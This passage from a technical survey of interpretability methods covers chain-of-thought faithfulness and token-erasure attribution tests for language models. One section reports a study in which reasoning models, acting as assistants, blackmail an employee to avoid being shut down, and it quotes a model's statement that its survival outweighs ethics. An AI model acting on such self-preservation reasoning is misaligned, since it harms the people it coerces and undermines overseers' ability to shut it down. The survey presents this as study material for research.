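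Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine an edit with a cut. They introduce an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", and delete everything after it. Their metric, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), uses a contrastive target. The margin M is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, and the score is

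NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

If the margin falls from 8 to 4, the score is 50. A negative score means that the margin grew after the error and the cut. Dividing by the clean margin makes scores comparable across models. The paper also divides every margin by a constant that reflects how widely the model's logits vary, and presents this as the basis for comparing models, but the constant cancels because it divides both margins.

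Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 100 examples per task. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, the scores were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek and 61.5 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, which contains logic puzzles about invented categories, they were 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma. (The paper's running text swaps the values for Llama and DeepSeek, but both results tables give them as they appear here.) Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its written reasoning was a justification after the fact.

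The design can't establish that. Unlike the clean version, the corrupted one contains an error and lacks all later steps, so Gemma may have become more confident because the text was shorter, regardless of the error. The authors acknowledge a related problem, that a low score may mean only that the steps before the error were already enough to determine the answer. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the later ones.

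The paper's other main claim is that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and then declines, so one could leave out the steps after the peak. Its table only partly supports this, because only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak in that range. The other six peak at points ranging from 63% to 100%. For two models, the peak on the logic puzzles is the last step, so there are no later steps to leave out.

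### Editing reasoning and rewriting what follows

Letting the model continue from the edit measures the total effect of a step, including its effect on what the model writes next. For their main test, Bogdan and colleagues went back to the start of each sentence and had the model write a new sentence, then the rest of its reasoning and an answer. They did this 100 times per sentence and compared the answers with those from 100 runs that kept the original sentence. They excluded runs in which the new sentence meant much the same as the original.

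Under this test, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work scored highest, above calculations. The score compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written, so a calculation may be necessary for the answer and still score low, because the model would have done it anyway once it had the plan. Since the sentence is replaced rather than deleted, the model never has to read text with a missing step.

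A regenerated continuation can restore an idea that the tester removed. If the model drops an idea at sentence 10 but restates it at sentence 12, the idea seems unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer returned. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model, acting as an assistant, could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each model, they used 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail.

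Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them permanently changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Planning statements had a much larger effect, which the simpler test had not revealed.

The finding about planning is less secure than it looks, because part of the measured effect may come from how the researchers selected runs. They kept only runs in which the idea never returned, and a run without any plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The same selection should, if anything, exaggerate the importance of self-preservation, so the finding that self-preservation has a small effect is more secure. However, that finding covers only written statements, and the model could still have such a motive without writing it down.

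Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns, and let the model continue. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other reasoning, and some were sampled from the model itself at the insertion point. The first two kinds barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100% for some types. Handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is.

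The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text, compared with 67.4% of the model's own. No effect was visible for 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the model's own. The model's own sentences were also worded differently and may simply have made stronger objections.

Another of their experiments separates a prompt's direct influence from its influence through the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model complete it 100 times. In the screening example,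 this is like changing John to Mary while keeping the favourable remark.

The more of the reasoning written under a hint the researchers kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had shaped many small decisions. For example, hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that they reconsidered less. But the researchers had selected reasoning that ended at the hinted answer, so it probably influenced the model's answer more than typical hinted reasoning would.

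Resampling one text hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. To study how Qwen3-8B judges job applications, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 reasoning traces for each combination of four names and eight résumés, and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the model's yes rate after each group. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified, for instance, made rejection much more likely. These averages reliably describe the effect of a type of sentence, but one sample per sentence is far too few to explain a particular decision.

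### Keeping the written reasoning and changing the model's states

A tester can also keep the whole text and change how the model processes it. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of those tokens changed. This resembles using a fixed continuation because the text stays the same. It shows which later sentences depend on the blocked one, but not what the model would have written without it.

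The results agreed only weakly with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures the total effect, while blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct one. Blocking doesn't fully isolate it, because the sentences in between also lose access to the blocked sentence, and their changed states affect everything after them. The authors also note that the model wasn't trained with blocked attention, so the method shares the validity problem of an ordinary erasure test.

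Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, have a model answer a question once directly and once after written reasoning, without editing any reasoning step. In both cases, they break down the state at the answer position with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a state as a combination of a few learned features. They then subtract the features the two states share from the direct answer's state and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

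Across five models and four datasets, removing shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of random ones. The overlap between the two states only weakly predicted the size of the drop. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median drop, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, for example at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on one dataset.

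Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. But in the main test, they change a state from a run without written reasoning, so the drop can't show that the reasoning influenced the answer. The same features also mattered when the researchers removed them after the reasoning. This shows that the model relies on similar internal information to answer with or without written reasoning, but not that any written step supplied that information.

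They also kept only the questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed. This keeps accuracy gains from distorting the comparison, but it excludes every case where writing the reasoning changed the model's answer, and those are the cases where the reasoning most clearly had an effect.

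## Choose how to remove or replace a token

To remove a token, a tester either closes the gap or puts something in it. Every later token then reads the changed text, so the choice of replacement can alter a test's result even when the attribution stays the same. Five methods are common:

| Method | What later tokens read in its place | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Later tokens move forward, and the words on either side may not fit together |
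| Placeholder (mask, unknown or padding symbol) | The symbol | An ordinary decoder has not learned that the symbol means "missing" |
| Blocked attention | Nothing, and all positions stay the same | The model never trained with tokens hidden in this way |
| Sampled substitute | Another word that fits | The score compares two words |
| Editor's rewrite | New words, usually in several places | The result also depends on the editor |

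### Deletion, placeholders and blocked attention

Deleting or replacing characters can move later tokens and also change how the text splits into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that read DNA. The test replaces one letter at a time with N. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and the Ns break up the groups, so after 20 to 50 replacements the input has 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter, so its count stays the same. The test therefore measures the effect of lost evidence in HyenaDNA, but in DNABERT-2 it mixes that effect with the effect of splitting the sequence differently.

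Replacing each token with one placeholder keeps the number of tokens fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with the padding token, *DMDIntel* (2026) masks the top-ranked tokens with whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-text tokens. Ordinary training doesn't teach a decoder that any of these placeholders means a word is missing. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs note this for padding tokens. End-of-text tokens usually separate unrelated documents in training, so replacing a sentence with them may also weaken the influence of everything before it.

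*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask symbol and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. That is doubtful for a model that never trained on the symbol. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) rejected the mask symbol even for classifiers built on BERT. BERT's pretraining includes the symbol, but its fine-tuning for classification does not.

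Blocking attention to a token leaves the text and all positions unchanged. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this by preventing every position from attending to the chosen token. The remaining tokens then share its attention weight, as they do after a deletion. This method does not remove the last token of the prompt, because the last position's state still starts from that token and the model predicts the next token from that state.

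### Why a decoder can't easily choose a fitting substitute

A substitute should fit the words on both sides of the gap. A masked language model can supply one in a single run, because it trained on that task. A decoder directly gives only the probability of a token after the text to its left. To include the text on the right, one needs Bayes' rule:

p(xᵢ | left, right) ∝ p(xᵢ | left) × p(right | left, xᵢ)

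The first factor comes from one run of the model. The second requires putting each candidate in the gap and computing the probability of all the text that follows.

Take "The film was ___ good, so we left", and suppose that only "not" and "very" can fill the gap. After "The film was", the model gives "not" a probability of 0.2 and "very" 0.8. The remaining text has a probability of 0.10 after "not" and 0.01 after "very". (All these numbers are invented.) The products are

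- "not": 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020
- "very": 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

Dividing by their sum, 0.028, gives "not" a probability of 0.71 and "very" 0.29. Given only the text to the left, "very" was four times as likely as "not". The later text makes "not" more likely, because people seldom leave a very good film.

This difference changes the attribution. Suppose a classifier calls the review negative with probability 0.9 when the word is "not" and 0.3 when it is "very". If the tester draws substitutes using only the text to the left, the average probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so removing "not" appears to lower the probability by 0.48. If the tester uses the text on both sides, the average is 0.73 and the drop is 0.17.

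A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and each candidate replacement needs its own model run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every candidate at each position in a 100-token prompt would take five million runs. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the gap, reaching about 3 × 10²³ for a five-token gap. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats filling a gap as sampling from an intractable distribution, and fine-tunes a model with reinforcement learning to sample from it approximately.

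Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do the full calculation for single tokens. Their score for a prompt token is

Aᵢ = log [ p(y | x) / Σᵥ p(v | left, right) × p(y | x with v at position i) ]

where y is the original continuation, kept fixed, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. All the probabilities come from the decoder under study, so no second model decides what counts as a plausible word. The cost limited the experiments to seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable substitutes to save computation, but leave that to future work.

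A negative score means the original continuation would be more probable with other words in the gap. One prompt began with "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B split into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model wrote a more coherent answer. It wrote the same answer when they changed the word to the nonsensical "Passentence".

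They also compared the score with five other methods on six of the models. They report that it was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to rank the methods.

### The rest of the text can reveal the removed word

In the film example, a reader who never sees "not" can still guess it from "so we left". Removing a token does not remove its information if other tokens carry the same information. This limits every score that averages over fitting substitutes, because the average includes the original word. The averaged probability can't fall below p(xᵢ | left, right) × p(y | x), so

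Aᵢ ≤ −log p(xᵢ | left, right)

With a probability of 0.71, "not" can score at most 0.34, even if the continuation would be impossible without it. A word with a probability of 0.9997 can score at most 0.0003.

Kim and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging to language models as input marginalization, using BERT for the probabilities of the substitutes. They illustrate the reason for averaging with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun". Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered a classifier's probability for "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977. "Not" would lower it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) also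 resamples removed words with a language model.

In 500 explanations of film reviews, input marginalization gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when tokens were replaced with padding. A further test replaced the top-ranked tokens with words sampled from BERT and measured the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for scores based on an unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for scores based on padding.

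Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) showed in *Double Trouble* that the erasure test favoured input marginalization because both used BERT to replace words. They compared input marginalization with leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it, in two versions of the test on BERT classifiers. When the test replaced words using BERT, input marginalization scored better on film reviews (0.492 against 0.507, where lower is better). When the test deleted words, leave-one-out scored better (0.424 against 0.473). In tests that retrained the classifier on the altered texts, the only statistically significant difference between the two methods favoured leave-one-out.

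They also found this ceiling on the scores of predictable words in practice. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The score for "hot" stayed near zero each of the three times the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, so it could not have reflected the classifier's behavior. Predictable words are common. Across three datasets, BERT's top guess was the missing word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time.

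Shilpika and colleagues see the same pattern in decoders. The surrounding text determined most prompt tokens with scores near zero, except in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They interpret this pattern as a sign that a model has learned the distribution of its training text well.

A near-zero score is close to right if the tester wants to know how much the output depends on information found only in "hot", but it doesn't show whether the model reads "hot" when it computes the output. Pham and colleagues consider leaving the original word out of the average, but the remaining candidates for "hot" have a combined probability of 0.0003, so the test would again use implausible text. They suggest removing whole phrases instead. Without "hot air balloons", little in the sentence would reveal any of the three words.

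Even removing every mention of a fact from a prompt may not remove the model's access to it, because the model may have learned it in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measured how much the output deteriorated when important sentences were missing from the input. The effect was limited for all the methods tested, which the paper attributes to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory. A small effect in such a test can mean that the model had another source for the fact.

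Realistic substitutes matter more when more words are removed. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while randomly deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. LIME, a surrogate method that deletes this many words, did slightly but consistently better on the retraining tests when BERT filled the gaps. An erasure test also removes many tokens at once, so it needs realistic substitutes more than leave-one-out does.

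### ReAGent: substitutes from a masked model

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use substitutes to score tokens for decoder-only models. Their method avoids the expensive calculation by taking the substitutes from RoBERTa. To explain one predicted token, it starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
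2. Measure the drop d in the probability of the target token.
3. Add log[(1 + d) / (1 − d)] to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract the same amount from the scores of the others.

If the probability drops by 0.5, for example, the score of each replaced token rises by 1.1 and the score of every other token falls by 1.1. A single round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens caused the drop, but over many random choices, the scores of the tokens that matter rise more often than they fall. The process stops when the target is still among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. The final scores are averages over three runs.

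Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other attribution methods on six GPT and OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They measured comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than random. On one dataset, the models had to complete a text using a word far back in the prompt, such as "Nashville" after an earlier "Tennessee". ReAGent averaged 5.4 on this dataset, and the next best method averaged 1.9. On biographies from Wikipedia, ReAGent's average was 1.98, only slightly above the next best method's 1.91.

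These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear, because the test zeroed random parts of each token's embedding, and more of them for tokens with higher scores. An ordinary decoder never trains on such embeddings, so the test fails the validity condition even though ReAGent's own replacements are fluent.

A comparison in the paper's appendix raises the same doubt. Zhao and Shan also tried random words from the vocabulary as substitutes. In all six models, random words gave higher comprehensiveness than RoBERTa's predictions, for instance 5.6 against 2.3 on the smallest GPT-2. RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed, as it needed 108 to 364 rounds on average, depending on the model, while random words needed more than 3,000. Random words may have scored well because they disrupt the text in much the same way as the zeroed embeddings in the test, or because the method ran for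 longer.

### Rewrites by a trained editor

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations should rely on realistic inputs because readers expect an explanation to show which features the model learned to use, not how it reacts to strange text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore use a second decoder, the editor, to rewrite the text.

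To train the editor, they masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in each training text. They then gave it the masked text, the text's label (such as "positive"), a special marker and finally the original text. The editor reads the whole masked text before it starts to write, so it can use the words on both sides of each gap even though it only attends backwards. It learns to write fitting words directly, so it doesn't have to score every candidate word. They trained three editors, based on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B.

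The test then works as follows:

1. The model under study labels a text, and an attribution ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the runner-up.
2. The tester masks the top 10% of tokens and gives the editor the masked text and the runner-up label.
3. The editor fills the gaps, and the model labels the new text.
4. If the label has not changed, the tester masks 20% of the tokens, and continues in steps of 10 points up to 50%.

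The test treats an attribution as more faithful if the label flips after fewer tokens have changed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied it to two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and a general-purpose one tuned to follow instructions. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and news stories in four categories (AG-News).

They first checked whether the changed texts were unusual for the model. For each dataset and model, they computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. They counted a changed text as out-of-distribution if its negative log-likelihood exceeded the 99th percentile of the originals. The table gives the percentage of changed SST-2 texts over that threshold for the instruction-tuned model, averaged over the five levels of masking.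 The columns show which attribution was used to choose the tokens.

| Replacement | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-J-6B editor | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

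The deletion row shows why comparing attributions by deletion can mislead. Deleting the tokens that KernelSHAP selected pushed 81% of texts over the threshold, compared with 20% for the tokens with the largest gradients. If the model's output changes more after KernelSHAP's deletions, that may be because they damaged the text more.

The figures for the symbols may be misleading because the likelihood of a text presumably includes the probability of the symbol itself, which will be tiny if the symbol was very rare in the training data. A text could then cross the threshold even if the symbol had little effect on how the model processes later words.

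For the fine-tuned model, every figure for these three attributions was below 3%, whichever replacement was used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged input. Fine-tuning may instead make the likelihood worse at detecting such input. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language that this detection relies on. A model that no longer distinguishes normal text from text full of mask symbols may still misclassify the masked text.

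### How the attributions did

The next table gives the results on SST-2 with the Pythia-1.4B editor. "Masked" is the average percentage of tokens masked when the label flipped, counting failures as 50%. "Flipped" is the percentage of labels that flipped.

| Attribution | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: flipped | Instruction-tuned: masked | Instruction-tuned: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
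| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |

For the fine-tuned model, the simple gradient norm was clearly better than random, and it also did well on IMDB. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, did no better than random on SST-2. Its settings may be partly responsible, because the path started at a vector of zeros and had only five steps. Leave-one-out also used zeros, and realistic rewriting in the test doesn't correct an attribution that was computed from strange inputs.

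For the instruction-tuned model, all the differences were smaller. On AG-News, no attribution method consistently beat random selection, and with the Pythia-1.4B editor, random selection needed slightly less masking than any attribution method. With 200 texts and flip rates around 30%, two rates have to differ by about nine points to be two standard errors apart, assuming independent samples, and many of the differences are smaller than that.

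Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether different replacements rank the attributions in the same order. All the replacements gave similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors did for the instruction-tuned model. Deletion, symbols and blocked attention gave inconsistent rankings there. This supports using an editor, though the three editors had the same kind of training and may share biases.

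### Doubts about the editor test

The likelihood check measures fluency. If the editor turns "a clear sense of purpose" into "a clear lack of purpose", the new text is just as fluent but means the opposite. The editor is meant to make such changes, so the test measures whether rewriting the chosen places can push the model towards another label. An editor can do that even where the original word was unimportant, for example by turning "this film" into "this disaster". Such rewrites could explain why randomly chosen gaps flipped 22.5% of the fine-tuned model's labels on SST-2.

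The result also depends on how capable the editor is. On IMDB with the instruction-tuned model, filling random gaps flipped 30% of labels when the editor was Pythia-1.4B and 55.5% when it was GPT-J. Attributions are therefore comparable only when tested with the same editor, and a label may fail to flip because of the editor rather than the attribution. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) found that rewrites by large language models read naturally but often failed to change a BERT classifier's output. Older methods that used the classifier's internals to choose substitutes changed it more often. An editor may also flip a label for the wrong reason, by exploiting a shortcut in the model under study, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge.

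Using an editor to produce a fluent rewrite makes the changed input more realistic. But the rewrite still changes how the model processes later words, so it can't separate one token's contribution from its effect on other tokens.

The experiments covered only classification, where a flip is easy to recognize. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave other tasks to future work and note that running the editor on long texts takes more compute. They also used only one small model family, so it is unclear how well much larger current models handle deletions or mask symbols.

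A tester can use the likelihood check without an editor. The tester computes the threshold from unchanged prompts, then reports how many changed prompts exceed it for each attribution. If one attribution's removals exceed the threshold far more often than another's, the larger change they cause in the output is not good evidence that the attribution's scores are more faithful.

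## Train the model to accept missing tokens

A tester who controls a model's training can teach it to handle missing tokens. Researchers first did this by training a new model after every removal, and later by training one model to accept any pattern of missing tokens. The second approach works well for masked models such as RoBERTa. Decoder-only models have only partial versions of it, and the largest attempt, Steerling-8B, also changes how the model generates text.

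### Retraining after each removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes an attribution for every text in a dataset, masks the highest-scoring tokens and trains a new model on the masked texts. If the new model does worse than one trained on randomly masked texts, the attribution has found tokens that the task requires.

The retrained model has learned to handle missing tokens, but the attribution explains the original model. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the original model relied only on "superb". A faithful attribution ranks "superb" first. ROAR masks it, the retrained model learns to rely on "wonderful" instead, and accuracy stays the same. The faithful attribution then appears no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that when accuracy doesn't fall, either the attribution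 is unfaithful or the dataset contains redundant information.

Recursive ROAR, a 2022 refinement, masks the tokens in small steps, retraining the model and recomputing the attribution after each one. Once "superb" is masked, the retrained model relies on "wonderful", the new attribution ranks that word first, and masking it lowers accuracy. Redundancy no longer hides the effect, but the test still evaluates a retrained model instead of the original model that needed explaining.

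Madsen, Reddy and Chandar identify two more faults in retraining. It leaks the correct label, presumably because an attribution computed for that label also determines where the gaps go, so the new model can learn to infer the label from the gaps. It also takes a lot of compute, since a full comparison with ten levels of masking, nine attribution methods and five random seeds would require 450 training runs per dataset.

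### Masked fine-tuning

Their alternative needs one training run per model, whatever the number of attributions. They call it masked fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Divide each training batch in half and leave one half unchanged.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100%, and mask that share of its tokens at random.
3. Train the model to predict the usual labels for both halves.
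4. Decide when to stop using a validation set that contains each text twice, once unchanged and once randomly masked.

Drawing a new masking rate for each text matters because an erasure test erases up to 100% of the tokens. If every token had a fixed 15% chance of being masked, only about one 20-token text in 4,000 would have half or more of its tokens masked. With a uniformly drawn rate, about half of such texts would.

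Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested masked fine-tuning with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on unmasked text did not fall on average, and on some tasks it rose. When they masked every training text instead of half, accuracy did fall, and training often failed to converge. Masking half caused convergence problems only on two synthetic question-answering datasets with the larger RoBERTa, where up to three of five runs were unstable. Masked fine-tuning also took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

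When every token was masked, the models fine-tuned without masking did worse than always guessing the most frequent class, while those fine-tuned with masking reached that baseline. This tests only the most extreme level of masking, and there is no obvious baseline for a text with 40% of its words missing.

For the levels in between, the researchers used a statistical test called MaSF, which checks whether the model's internal states look unusual. They first recorded the distribution of each internal value over validation texts with random masks. For a new text, they computed a p-value for each internal value from how extreme it was relative to its distribution. They then combined these into one p-value per text, and those into one for the whole dataset.

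The last step uses Simes's method, which sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th one by n/i and takes the smallest result. If one text out of 100 has a p-value of 0.0001, the combined value is at most 0.01. A single very strange text can therefore make the whole dataset fail at the 5% level.

They ran the test separately for each attribution, because an attribution may lead to combinations of tokens that random masking rarely produces. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, only that the test found no difference. The test can also raise false alarms. On bAbI-2, one of the synthetic datasets, it rejected fully masked texts even though the model handled them as well as it should. The researchers suspect that the validation set contained too few almost fully masked texts for a reliable comparison.

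### The area score

The erasure test then runs on the fine-tuned model itself. As in Recursive ROAR, the tester recomputes the attribution after masking each 10% of the tokens. Let A(x) be the model's accuracy when the attribution has chosen a share x of the tokens to mask, and R(x) its accuracy when the choice is random. The score is the area between the two curves:

ACU = average over x of [R(x) − A(x)]

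A score of 10 means that, averaged over all levels of masking, accuracy was 10 percentage points lower than with random masking. A negative score means the attribution did worse than random. A relative version, RACU, divides the score by the average of R(x) − R(1), which is the area for an imaginary attribution that removes all useful information in the first step.

The table gives some of the scores for the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2 (film reviews) and bAbI-2. A signed attribution distinguishes tokens that support the prediction from tokens that oppose it, while an unsigned one keeps only the size of each score.

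| Attribution | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that methods that mask tokens, such as leave-one-out, are the most faithful, because the model now handles masks properly. On SST-2, signed leave-one-out scores 51.6 and the gradient norm only 12.2, but most of that gap comes from the signs, since leave-one-out scores 16.6 without them. In a fair comparison between signed methods, leave-one-out still scores higher than integrated gradients on SST-2, 51.6 to 31.8, but the two tie on bAbI-2.

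Signs matter this much because a signed attribution can mask the words that support "positive" first and leave those that support "negative", so the model confidently gives the wrong label. The table's relative scores imply that the imaginary attribution would score about 30 on SST-2. Since the two classes are about equally common, accuracy under random masking must average about 80%. Under signed leave-one-out it averages just under 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that comparing signed with unsigned methods might be unfair.

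Beam search looks for the masking order that maximizes the score itself, keeping the best few partial orders at each step and extending them. Its 56.4 is therefore an estimate of the best possible score on this test, not independent evidence that the explanation is good. The search is practical only because each test takes little compute on this model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues present this as a new direction for the field, in which researchers build models whose explanations are easy to measure and then search for the explanation that scores best.

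A test that recomputes the attribution at every step evaluates the attribution method more than the explanation a user sees, which is a single list of scores computed on the full text. To judge that list, a tester has to keep its ranking fixed and accept that redundant words will lower the score.

The score also requires correct labels because it uses accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg's second rule rules out using such labels, because explanations of a model's mistakes should be testable too. Measuring how often the model's prediction stays the same after masking would remove the need for labels.

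Finally, the method tests the deployed model only if that model had masked fine-tuning. If a company has already released a model without it, fine-tuning a copy produces another substitute for the released model. The experiments also don't show that masked fine-tuning made the attributions more faithful, because that would require valid scores for the ordinary model, and the test is invalid for ordinary models. The researchers did compare the relative scores with those from Recursive ROAR, where the gradient norm on SST-2 scored 26.1 instead of 40.4, but the two tests used different models.

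### Would the same training work for a decoder?

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar say only that their approach does not immediately generalize to decoder-only models and that supporting masks in these models is likely more complex. There are four plausible difficulties, most of which make supporting masks harder but not impossible.

The first is that next-token training contains no text with gaps, but a developer can add them. The simplest way is to replace random tokens in the input with a mask symbol and still train the model to predict the real next token. If x is the original text and z is the text with masks, the training loss is

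L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The model only has to read mask symbols, not produce them. A decoder gets more training examples from each masked text than a classifier does, because it makes a prediction at every position, and each prediction uses a prefix with a different set of missing tokens.

Another difficulty is that a gap changes the context for every later prediction. During training this makes many predictions harder at once. But it also teaches the model what the mask means. If the gaps are placed without regard to the words, the predictions that minimize this loss are

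p(xₜ | visible) = Σᵥ p(v | visible) × p(xₜ | visible, v)

where "visible" stands for the unmasked tokens before position t, and v runs over the possible words in a single gap. This is the average over fitting substitutes that Shilpika and colleagues computed by trying every token in the vocabulary. For the earlier review, "The film was ___ good, so we left", an ideally trained decoder would give the average probability of a negative verdict, 0.73, in a single run. By the end of the prompt it has read the words on both sides of the gap, so it can take "so we left" into account. A real model would only approximate this average.

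Training also doesn't have to cover every possible mask. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ masks, which is about a million for 20 tokens and 10³⁰ for 100, so no training run can include them all. RoBERTa's masked fine-tuning didn't cover them all either, and it still passed the in-distribution test. A model generalizes from the masks it has seen to others, much as it does with sentences, but training does need to include the right kinds of mask.

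A test of a decoder's long output masks the prompt and leaves the continuation whole. If training masks half of the tokens in a text at random, a given run of 20 tokens has about a one in a million chance of staying intact, so the model would rarely see a heavily masked prompt followed by an intact continuation. Drawing separate masking rates for the beginning and the rest of each text would fix this.

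The remaining difficulty is that the model must still write well after mask training. A general-purpose decoder has to keep all its abilities, not just its accuracy on one task as a classifier does. We can't work out in advance how much mask training would weaken those abilities, so we have to measure it.

None of these four obstacles rules out mask training in principle. A firmer limit is that mask training changes the model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use that they can't retrain.

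A developer who tried this training could adapt the check that masks the whole prompt. The model should then predict the first token of a continuation at least as well as a table of how often each token occurs in that position. A model that does worse has not learned to treat the mask as missing information.

### Partial remedies for existing decoders

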